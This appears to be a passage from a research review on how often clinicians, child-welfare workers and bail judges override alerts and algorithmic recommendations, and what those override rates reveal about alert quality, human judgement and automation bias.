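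Edrees, Amato and colleagues (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, studied a newly installed commercial record system. Doctors overrode nearly 96 percent of more than 16,000 interaction alerts. They overrode 87 percent of the alerts for the most severe interactions, which the hospital had previously classed as "hard stops" that doctors could not bypass. Edrees and colleagues reviewed all 193 overrides of these most severe alerts and a random sample of 371 others. They judged 45.4 percent of the reviewed overrides appropriate, but only one of the 193 (0.5 percent) for the most severe interactions.

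### Override rate and appropriateness by type of alert

If override rates measured the quality of alerts, doctors would most often be right to override the alerts they override most. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) compiles override rates and the share of overrides judged appropriate from 23 studies. Its table contains at least one mistake, since it lists 66 percent as one study's override rate when that figure was the share of overrides judged appropriate. The rows for the outpatient, inpatient and intensive-care studies agree with those studies' own summaries wherever both give a figure by alert type.

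| Setting | Type of alert | Override rate | Share of reviewed overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Outpatients | Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Outpatients | Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Outpatients | Cheaper or preferred substitute | 85% | 57% |
| Outpatients | Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Inpatients | Allergy | 82% | 97% |
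| Inpatients | Drug interaction | 68% | 62% |
| Inpatients | Duplicate drug | 52% | 98% |
| Intensive care | Allergy | 84% | 83% |
| Intensive care | Drug interaction | 92% | 82% |
| Intensive care | Dose | 97% | 44% |
| Intensive care | Kidney function | 97% | 88% |
| Intensive care | Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2% | 14% |
| Commercial system | Most severe interactions | 87% | 0.5% |

Outpatient doctors overrode alerts about allergies, age and kidney function at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. In intensive care, doctors overrode 97 percent of both dose and kidney alerts, but reviewers agreed with the kidney overrides twice as often as the dose overrides. Duplicate-drug alerts had fairly low override rates, and nearly all those overrides were sound.

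The intensive-care rows call for caution because the override rates cover every alert of each type, while the reviewers looked only at subtypes the researchers had picked for their frequency and clinical importance, which made up about a tenth of all the alerts. The 14 percent for older patients is also based on only 21 overrides. But the outpatient comparison alone shows that alerts with the same override rate can differ enormously in how often the doctor was right to override them.

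The figures for kidney alerts also depend heavily on how the rule is written. The outpatient alerts mostly concerned drugs and doses that did need changing. In intensive care, about half of the reviewed kidney overrides involved alerts for electrolytes such as potassium and magnesium. The researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant, and the hospital's older software did not have them.

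### False alerts, justified overrides and non-adherence

An override can be appropriate because the alert was wrong, or because the alert was right but the doctor had a good reason to proceed despite it, such as a plan to monitor the patient's heart rhythm. If reviewers judge only whether an override was appropriate, they group these cases together, although only a wrong alert is a software error.

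*Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* (McCoy, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) proposed a dashboard on which reviewers would judge the alert and the clinician's response separately. McCoy and co-authors had earlier developed a framework for such reviews and applied it to medication alerts for patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Reviewers first ask whether the alert should have appeared for this patient, then whether the situation called for a response and how urgently.

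The answers separate several outcomes. The alert succeeds if it was relevant and the clinician responded properly. If it was relevant and the clinician ignored it without good reason, the framework classes the case as non-adherence. An override is justifiable if the clinician was right not to follow the alert. Another category covers unintended adverse consequences, as when a clinician follows a bad alert and stops a drug the patient needs. The false positive rate, the share of alerts that should not have appeared, is a separate figure from the override rate.

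In a later study of kidney alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital, staff overrode all of the 37,100 alerts recommending a change of dose and the 5,095 recommending that they avoid a drug, the trade publication EHRIntelligence reported. Reviewers examined 300 alerts of each kind. They judged 90.5 percent of the dose overrides appropriate, and they judged that only 12.5 percent of the dose alerts should have appeared. The high rate of appropriate overrides may therefore reflect unnecessary alerts as well as careful staff.

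Of 1,000 such dose alerts, all overridden by doctors, about 875 would be false and 125 relevant, and reviewers would call 95 of the overrides inappropriate. If doctors were right to override every false alert, all 95 mistakes fall among the 125 relevant ones, so doctors were wrong to override about three quarters of the relevant alerts. The 90.5 percent figure is high only because so few alerts were relevant. For the "avoid" alerts, where 29.6 percent were relevant and 76.5 percent of overrides were appropriate, the same calculation gives about four fifths.

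Because staff overrode every alert, the detection rate and the false override rate in the override formula were both 100 percent.

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see many irrelevant alerts may stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Fierce Healthcare, a trade news site, described a two-year-old boy whose record listed an allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics. Staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him alternative drugs. When a new and relevant allergy alert appeared, they overrode that too, and he kept receiving a drug he should not have had.

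When Brigham and Women's Hospital replaced its own software with a commercial system in 2015, it lost most of the adjustments it had made over the years in response to research and complaints from users. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, compared the last three months of 2011 with the same months of 2015 in intensive care. Overridden alerts rose from 1,030 to 5,535 although doctors wrote fewer orders, so overrides per 100 orders rose from about 2 to 15.

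Doctors also became more likely to override warnings about the same drug combinations. Several drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm by lengthening a phase of the heartbeat called the QT interval, and both systems warned against combining them. The override rate for haloperidol with another such drug rose from 73 to 96 percent, and the rate for amiodarone rose from 67 to 98 percent. The pharmacology of these combinations was the same, but the number and timing of other alerts had changed. The commercial system showed all the alerts together when the doctor signed the orders and let the doctor override several at once. An alert's override rate therefore depends partly on the alerts around it, though the comparison can't separate the effect of their number from that of their timing.

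Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, found evidence against alert fatigue as the main explanation for overrides. Over four days, 461 physicians in a large teaching hospital system saw 2,455 alerts and overrode 93 percent of them, despite intensive local efforts to cut unnecessary alerts. Physicians who saw more alerts were not significantly more likely to override them. But each physician saw an average of only 1.3 alerts a day, and four days of data could not show whether physicians had already learned to ignore alerts after years of poor ones. If they had, those who saw few alerts during the study might override them just as often as the rest.

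The override rate also varies with the doctor and the patient. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* counted 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, and doctors overrode 64 percent of them. Residents overrode 64 percent and faculty physicians 56 percent. The rate was 57 percent for the most severely ill patients and 69 percent for the least ill. A hospital that compared two alerts without allowing for such differences might attribute a gap in override rates to the alerts' rules when it came from which doctors were on shift.

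### Using override rates to retire alerts

A hospital with too many alerts needs a way to choose which to remove, and the override rate is easy to obtain because the software already logs it. The rate is a good measure of burden because every override is an interruption that did not change the order. An alert that staff override thousands of times a month takes up their time regardless of its medical merits.

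High override rates can also point to a malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, published in 2025, describes several design faults. One alert asked doctors to verify a patient's home medications, but it appeared if they opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part. Another was meant for staff admitting patients to hospital but also interrupted outpatient clinicians who opened the record. Dismissals of these alerts reflected a real fault, although the log would not show what it was.

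The intensive-care review found similar faults. The software warned about two anticoagulants when a doctor was switching from one to the other, because it treated the old prescription as still active. It also warned about simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, without applying the dose limits in clinical guidelines. Changing the rules could fix both faults without dropping the whole category of warning.

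*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) notes that there is no established threshold for how often clinicians should accept alerts, but that experts have suggested at least 60 percent, based on opinion. Of the outpatient alerts in the table, only the duplicate-drug alert would meet this threshold. A hospital that used it as a cut-off and retired the rest would lose the kidney alerts, where doctors were wrong in 88 percent of the overrides that reviewers checked. It would also lose the most severe interaction alerts on the commercial system.

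A correct alert can also have a low acceptance rate because clinicians already know the information, though a less experienced doctor may still need it. Hospital clinicians interviewed for a 2026 study, *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, called some interaction and allergy alerts "good to know" even though the alerts often did not change treatment. The override rate for such an alert is poor evidence that the rule is wrong. Removing the alert would reduce the burden on clinicians, but a hospital could instead show it without interrupting, or suppress it for patients who have already taken the drug safely.

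### Reasons that clinicians give

Clinicians often give no reason for an override or choose a vague one, so the recorded reasons often don't show whether the alert was mistaken. Researchers collected 291,890 overrides of interaction alerts at six American Veterans Affairs medical centres. The software required a reason for critical alerts, yet 53 percent of the responses were "no reason provided". In the intensive-care study, the most common reason for overriding an interaction alert was "Will monitor", which describes what the doctor plans to do but not whether the alert was right.

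*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* shows the same pattern for an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. They most often said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Counting all 742 overrides as disagreement would overstate how often users thought the recommendation was wrong.

The commercial system in intensive care did offer "Inaccurate warning" as a reason. Clinicians chose it for 268 of 26,501 overrides, or 1 percent, and only 22 of 493 clinicians ever used it. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* reviewed the 93 cases that concerned doses, allergies or interactions and found 61 of the overrides appropriate. Clinicians were right in 40 of 48 allergy cases, usually because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble,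 but in none of the 15 interaction cases. An explicit report that the software was wrong was therefore fairly reliable for allergy alerts but unreliable for interaction alerts.

Overrides in those allergy cases rarely led to a corrected record. Reviewers found records that listed an allergy to saline because someone had entered it together with another drug, and a seafood allergy recorded as an allergy to iodine. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries during the patients' time in intensive care, so the others would go on producing the same false alerts.

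### How much the reviewers' judgement is worth

Pairs of reviewers usually agree with each other. Studies measure this agreement with kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Poly and colleagues found values between 0.79 and 0.97. High agreement is expected, because the research team writes detailed criteria in advance, revises them until everyone accepts them, and trains the reviewers to apply them. Reviewers can therefore agree even when a criterion they share is wrong.

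Different review criteria can produce very different results. In the main intensive-care study, reviewers considered the patient's heart tracing before treatment and judged 82 percent of interaction overrides appropriate. Most of these overrides involved drugs that affect the QT interval. Another pair of reviewers assessed overrides of the 15 interaction warnings that doctors had labelled inaccurate. These were also mostly QT warnings, from a similar set of units in overlapping months, but the reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate. Their criteria counted an override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at any risk of the harm described, however rare. Doctors may also have applied the "inaccurate" label to unusual cases, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap. The high agreement within each pair of reviewers (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87) did not reveal this difference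 between the pairs.

The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on which clinicians are sampled. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found 68.2 percent of interaction overrides appropriate in primary care, but its 496 cases came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. This is a sensible way to look for bad habits, but it can't give the share for all clinicians, who may be more selective about what they override.

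The reviewers also read the chart with more time and information than the doctor had. If they know that the patient later came to harm, hindsight bias may make the original decision look worse than it was. Sometimes the review criteria themselves include later events. In the study of "Inaccurate warning" overrides, continuing a patient's home medication counted as inappropriate if the chart recorded a possible adverse reaction during the hospital stay. Reviewers could therefore judge the same decision, made on the same evidence, differently depending on what happened to the patient afterwards.

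Charts are also incomplete. A doctor may have spoken to a specialist or weighed a risk without writing it down, and reviewers may then conclude that the doctor had no reason for the override. The intensive-care researchers acknowledged that they might not have considered every factor behind a decision. Interviewing doctors at the time of the override would help, but having to justify each one may change how they behave.

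Most of the studies leave out accepted alerts, a more serious gap that McCoy and colleagues criticized in 2015. Reviewing only overrides misses cases where doctors follow bad advice, which is where automation bias would show up. Accepting a false alert can, for example, deprive a patient of a useful drug.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* is an exception because its reviewers examined both overridden and accepted alerts. For 20 frequently overridden alerts, they sampled 200 cases in which the doctor had overridden the alert and 182 in which the doctor had apparently accepted it. Only 7.3 percent of the alerts were clinically relevant. This supports the idea that frequently overridden alerts tend to be poor, but the study had no comparison group of rarely overridden ones.

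The same study found that the log could be misleading, because many doctors who seemed to accept an alert later prescribed the same drug again. The researchers therefore counted a case as an override if the patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours. A hospital that relied on the first click would have recorded these doctors as agreeing with the software and underestimated its override rate.

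### Alerts from machine-learning models

For alerts that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the published figures mostly cover the model's accuracy and clinicians' opinions of it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, reports that in an external test of the Epic Sepsis Model, only 12 percent of alerts concerned patients who had sepsis. Clinicians who judged every alert perfectly would have dismissed the other 88 percent. An override rate near 90 percent could therefore reflect good judgement, if clinicians kept the right alerts, or total inattention, if they kept a random tenth.

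The review also describes TREWS, a sepsis warning system. In a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. An unaddressed alert may not be an override, because the clinician may never have opened it. Clinicians may also respond faster to some kinds of patient, so the difference does not show how often they were right not to act on an alert.

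Clinicians in the 2026 interview study rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative, and *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, also from 2026, found that many trainees considered them disruptive and unhelpful. These opinions are not specific to machine learning, because sepsis alerts can come from simple rules as well as from trained models. They also don't provide a detection rate, since a clinician may find a system irritating and still notice the few alerts that matter.

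Expert review would be harder for a predictive model than for a medication rule, where a reviewer can check a fact such as whether the patient has a penicillin allergy. A sepsis model estimates a risk. If it gives a patient a 30 percent chance of sepsis and she stays well, that does not make the alert wrong. Reviewers would have to decide what a reasonable clinician should have done at that level of risk, using only what the chart contained at the time. They would also need to include the sepsis patients for whom the model raised no alert.

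## Overrides compared with what happened afterwards

Expert reviewers can share a mistaken criterion, so other studies compare overrides with something reviewers don't supply, such as a corrected score or a person's later behaviour. Laboratory experiments on automation bias do this by planting errors. Researchers can't plant errors in real decisions about children or defendants, so they look for faults that have already occurred or cases that were assigned to decision-makers by chance.

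Most of the tools in these studies are statistical models or points systems that predict what will happen to someone, and a staff member or judge makes the final decision.

### A fault in a child-welfare tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" a report of child maltreatment, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which shows a risk score from 1 to 20. Two models use county records to estimate the chance that each child will be placed outside the home and the chance of another call about the child. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the case. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

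For a time, faulty database queries fed the models zeros instead of the true values, which made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the original and recalculated scores. Their data contained 11,802 cases in which workers had a free choice. Most of the scores shown were correct or nearly correct.

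Workers overrode the mandatory label, by not screening in the case, in 34 percent of all cases that carried it and 43 percent of those that should not have. The difference was larger when the tool showed too low a score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, against about 30 percent of the rest. They were less successful with overestimates, and were clearly less likely to screen in cases with inflated scores only when those scores were in the highest range.

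Later investigations partly support the workers' choices. Among the screened-in cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. But nobody investigated the cases that workers screened out, so this comparison can't show how many families in need the workers missed.

The recalculated score is what the model would have produced with correct inputs, but it can still be wrong about a family. Some of the recalculated inputs also reflected later information. For example, the person listed as the perpetrator could change as a case developed. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes were unlikely to affect the scores as much as the faulty zeros did.

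It is also unclear whether workers noticed that particular scores were wrong. They could read the county's raw records, which held the correct values, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A worker who formed her own view from the call and the records, without looking at the score, would also have screened in more of the underestimated cases.

The tool changed workers' decisions. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label on the recalculated scores, workers screened in 58 percent before the tool arrived and 71 percent afterwards. Yet within that group the rate was about the same whatever score the tool displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, so it is unclear why the rate rose. Workers may have learned which kinds of family the tool scored as high-risk and applied that knowledge even when a particular score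 was wrong.

### Why the overrides raised no alarm

De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the fault was discovered some time after the tool went into use, but not who discovered it or how. They suggest that workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that workers did not detect it. Nothing in their account suggests that anyone found the fault by analysing overrides.

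The override formula helps explain why the overall override rate would have been a poor way to detect the fault. Suppose 20 percent of the mandatory labels were wrong (an invented figure). Workers overrode 43 percent of the wrong labels and 34 percent of all labels, so they would have overridden about 32 percent of the right ones. Without the fault, the overall rate would have been about 32 percent instead of 34. A manager could easily miss a rise of two percentage points, and if the fault was there from the first day, there was no earlier rate for comparison.

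The overrides of low scores would have been more useful. Workers screened in around 30 percent of the cases with the lowest displayed scores, but only a very small fraction of those with the lowest recalculated scores. So most of the families they screened in despite a very low displayed score must have had a higher recalculated score. If someone at the county had compared the tool's inputs with the records for a few dozen of these cases, they would probably have found the false zeros.

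### Bail judges and the algorithm's recommendations

After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant can go free until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, for an overall rate of 18 percent.

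The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so misconduct is a reasonable measure of how well they decided. The comparison is still difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done (the selective labels problem) and because judges differ in how strict they are. A judge who releases few people may see little misconduct even if she is no better than the algorithm at predicting it.

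To account for differences in strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but uses a different cutoff therefore gets the same result as the algorithm, and she does better or worse only if she releases different people.

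This comparison still requires the misconduct rate for everyone the algorithm would have released, including people whom judges detained. That rate can be estimated because judges worked in rotating shifts. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people.

Angelova and colleagues estimated what the misconduct rate would be if every defendant with a score below some cut-off were released. A very lenient judge would release nearly all of these defendants, so the misconduct rate among those she released would be close to the rate for the whole group. No judge needs to be that lenient, because the researchers can plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fit a line and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8 percent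 for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, just over 80 percent of the total, and 14.7 percent for all defendants. The researchers repeated the procedure at many cut-offs to cover every judge's release rate.

Without the rota, the study could have shown only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, because it would have had to allow for the possibility that every detained defendant would have offended if released, or that none would have.

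Using the rota, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points at the same release rates, an increase of about 15 percent. They published the paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, and its abstract gives the same shares.

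Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. Random release would have produced the average misconduct rate for all defendants, 14.7 percent, whereas the rate among those the judges released was 15.9 percent. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate, although total misconduct would have risen because more people would have been free. The 70 percent estimate is rather imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 6 points for the 90 percent estimate.

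The judges who seemed unskilled may have had other priorities, such as preventing violence rather than missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and then weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The results were similar, and 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm on the cost-weighted measure. When they divided the defendants by race, age, education and severity of charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm in each subgroup.

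These figures compare all of a judge's decisions with the algorithm's, so they don't identify which overrides were mistakes. A judge can do worse overall and still be right in many individual cases. The study also counted defendants as detained if they couldn't pay the bail a judge had set, so some overrides may have happened because a judge meant to release a defendant but misjudged what he could afford.

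### How the better judges differed

Judges who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others. They also overrode it at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on the factors the algorithm used. A court administrator could not have identified the skilled judges from override rates alone.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The skilled judges' decisions led to less misconduct than the model's imitation of them, which suggests that the extra information helped. The other judges' decisions led to more misconduct than the imitation, so the extra information apparently made their decisions worse.

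The written report that judges received before each hearing contained some of this extra information. Less skilled judges were especially reluctant to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing than the skilled judges to release defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

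Less skilled judges also released fewer defendants after handling the case of someone who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the skilled judges' rate hardly changed. Overrides therefore became more common for a few days for reasons unrelated to the algorithm or the defendants being judged.

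Judges' skill was fairly stable over time. A judge who seemed to do one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second half. A court could in principle identify its better judges by tracking outcomes, but the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to rely on alone. An engineer who wanted to retrain a model on overrides would face the same difficulty, since most of these judges' overrides would make its predictions of misconduct less accurate.

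### Overrides by hiring managers and physicians

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), as described by Angelova and colleagues in their account of related work, found that hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. In that setting, unlike in the bail court, a manager's override rate was related to the quality of their judgement. A software vendor would therefore have been wrong to treat frequent overrides as a sign of poor recommendations.

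Evidence from medicine is mixed, and it concerns clinical guidelines rather than predictive models. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and co-authors (2021), who studied patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Differences in how much patients stood to gain from treatment did not justify most of the physicians' departures from the guidelines, and many physicians decided no better than chance. But Finkelstein and co-authors (2022) found that physicians and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more, so some departures may reflect expertise.

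### Faulty inputs and uncertain forecasts

The Allegheny workers seem to have overridden the tool in the right places, while most of the bail judges would have done better to follow theirs. These results are compatible because the studies used different standards. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers with a faulty tool and credited them for moving towards the score it would have produced without the fault. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that was working as designed, and tested whether the judges predicted outcomes better than it did. The Allegheny workers might also have done worse than the algorithm on that test. However, the comparison of scores would have counted against them every time they rightly disagreed with a correctly calculated score.

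The two settings also differed in what people could find out. The fault in Allegheny replaced facts about a family's history with zeros, but a worker could still see the history by opening the records. No one can tell from a defendant's file whether he will come to court in three months. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a related distinction between diagnostic tasks, where a person can in principle know the right answer at the time, and prognostic tasks, where some uncertainty remains however skilled the person is.

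The medication alerts that clinicians labelled "inaccurate warning" follow the same pattern. Reviewers usually agreed with the clinicians about allergies, where the patient's past use of the drug was known, but not about interactions, which are possible future harms.

Working conditions may have contributed too. Allegheny's workers had time to search the records, while the bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant anything.

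People don't always catch factual errors, however. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied mistakes that people made when calculating recommended sentences under Maryland's guidelines. A judge could have found such a mistake by redoing the calculation, yet the mistakes still affected the sentences that judges imposed. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. A count of overrides would therefore have under-represented the errors that were too lenient.

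An override is better evidence of a model error when it rests on a fact that someone can check. A form that separates "the record is wrong" from "I disagree with the prediction" would let an organisation send the first kind of report straight to the people who maintain the data. It could judge disagreements by comparing them with later outcomes, where outcomes exist.

### Blame and bail in Kentucky

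Judges may also override a recommendation because of what could happen to them if they follow it. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that a bail judge's mistake becomes visible only when a released defendant commits a crime or misses court.

A June 2011 change in Kentucky law made it possible to study this pressure. The state already used a checklist that rated each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high, and judges could hear the rating by telephone before setting bail. The new law kept the same method of calculating risk but recommended that judges require no money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who wanted to override the recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk".

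Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, argues that if the recommendation only informed judges about risk, it should have had no effect, since they already had the ratings. But the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who got bail without a money requirement rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, relative to the change for high-risk defendants.

The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which may explain part of this rise, although Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with no risk factors who faced minor charges, whom judges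 would have recognised as low-risk without a rating.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges blame the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Judges might instead have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Either way, judges changed their decisions without learning anything new about the accuracy of the risk ratings.

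The override rate in Kentucky also depended on the score below which the law recommended release without money bail. The legislature set that limit at 14, which classed about 90 percent of defendants as low or moderate risk. Judges had been releasing only 32 percent of those defendants without money bail, so if they had carried on as before, they would have overridden about two thirds of the new recommendations. With a limit of 4, the number of recommended releases would have roughly matched the number judges were already granting, and they would have had far fewer reasons to override, even though the predictions would have been just as accurate.

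### Differences by race

Judges in Kentucky followed the recommendation more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants in the low and moderate risk groups received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants in these groups were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive it, and a gap also appeared between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

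Most of the difference came from which judges followed the recommendation. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a few counties more than 30 percent are. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. When Albright let the law's estimated effect vary by judge, the racial gap in that effect shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The remaining gap might be chance or might reflect some judges treating their own Black and white defendants differently.

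Judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, and Albright's results point to differences between courts as the reason. An analyst who looked only at statewide override rates could misread the pattern as a sign that the checklist underestimated Black defendants' risk. The results cover how often judges followed the recommendation, not whether the defendants later missed court or committed crimes, so they can't show whether the checklist was equally accurate for both groups.

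The pattern in Kentucky does not hold everywhere. After Allegheny County introduced its tool, workers screened in a larger share of high-risk cases for both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no sign that overrides had widened existing racial differences. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm would have, and judges who predicted misconduct more accurately than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

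## Experiments that plant errors and count how many people catch

In these experiments, researchers choose in advance which outputs will be wrong. They show participants a mix of correct and wrong outputs and count how often people reject each kind. This gives them the detection rate and the false override rate, which are both inputs to the override formula. Researchers can't get these rates from a live log. In a courtroom or a hospital, they have to work out afterwards which recommendations were wrong, and often they can't.

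The experimenter still has to be sure that a planted error really is an error. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, researchers wrote safe and unsafe treatment recommendations for six simulated sepsis patients. Before the experiment, they showed the recommendations to other doctors, who agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93 percent of the time.

Nearly all of these experiments come from medicine. Some use a mock-up that participants believe is an AI system, and others use a real model whose outputs the researchers have altered.

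### Radiologists and wrong mammogram categories

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists chose the right category in 79.7, 81.3 and 82.3 percent of cases, respectively, when the suggestion was correct, and in 19.8, 24.8 and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Only five of the 27 radiologists were very experienced, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, so that group's figures are the least certain.

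The false override rate is 100 minus each figure in the first set, because a radiologist who gave a wrong grade despite a correct suggestion had overridden it. The second set gives minimum detection rates because it counts only radiologists who gave the right grade despite a wrong suggestion. Others may have rejected the wrong suggestion but picked another wrong category, which a log would also record as an override.

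The table applies these rates to an invented clinic where the system makes 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong. It treats the minimum detection rates as exact. The last column shows the override rate if the number of wrong suggestions doubled to 100.

| Radiologists | Detection rate | False override rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct suggestions overridden | Override rate | Override rate with twice the errors |
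|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 10 | 40 | 193 | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 12 | 38 | 178 | 19.0% | 19.3% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 23 | 27 | 168 | 19.1% | 20.5% |

The inexperienced group's override rate would not change if the system made twice as many errors. Even the very experienced radiologists would miss more than half of the errors, and only about one in eight of their overrides would be responses to real errors.

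The false override rates are high partly because BI-RADS has several neighbouring categories, and radiologists can disagree about the category while agreeing on management. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, measured both. On malignant cases with sound AI guidance, early-stage residents chose the correct category 44 percent of the time and the correct management 92 percent. Counting every wrong category as an override would give a false override rate of 56 percent, while counting only wrong management decisions would give 8 percent. Misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, but advanced residents did as well as before.

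### A model with a consistent bias

The wrong mammogram suggestions were separate mistakes, whereas *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested models that made the same kind of mistake each time. One model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure.

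Without a model, clinicians were right in 73.0 percent of their assessments. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7 percent.

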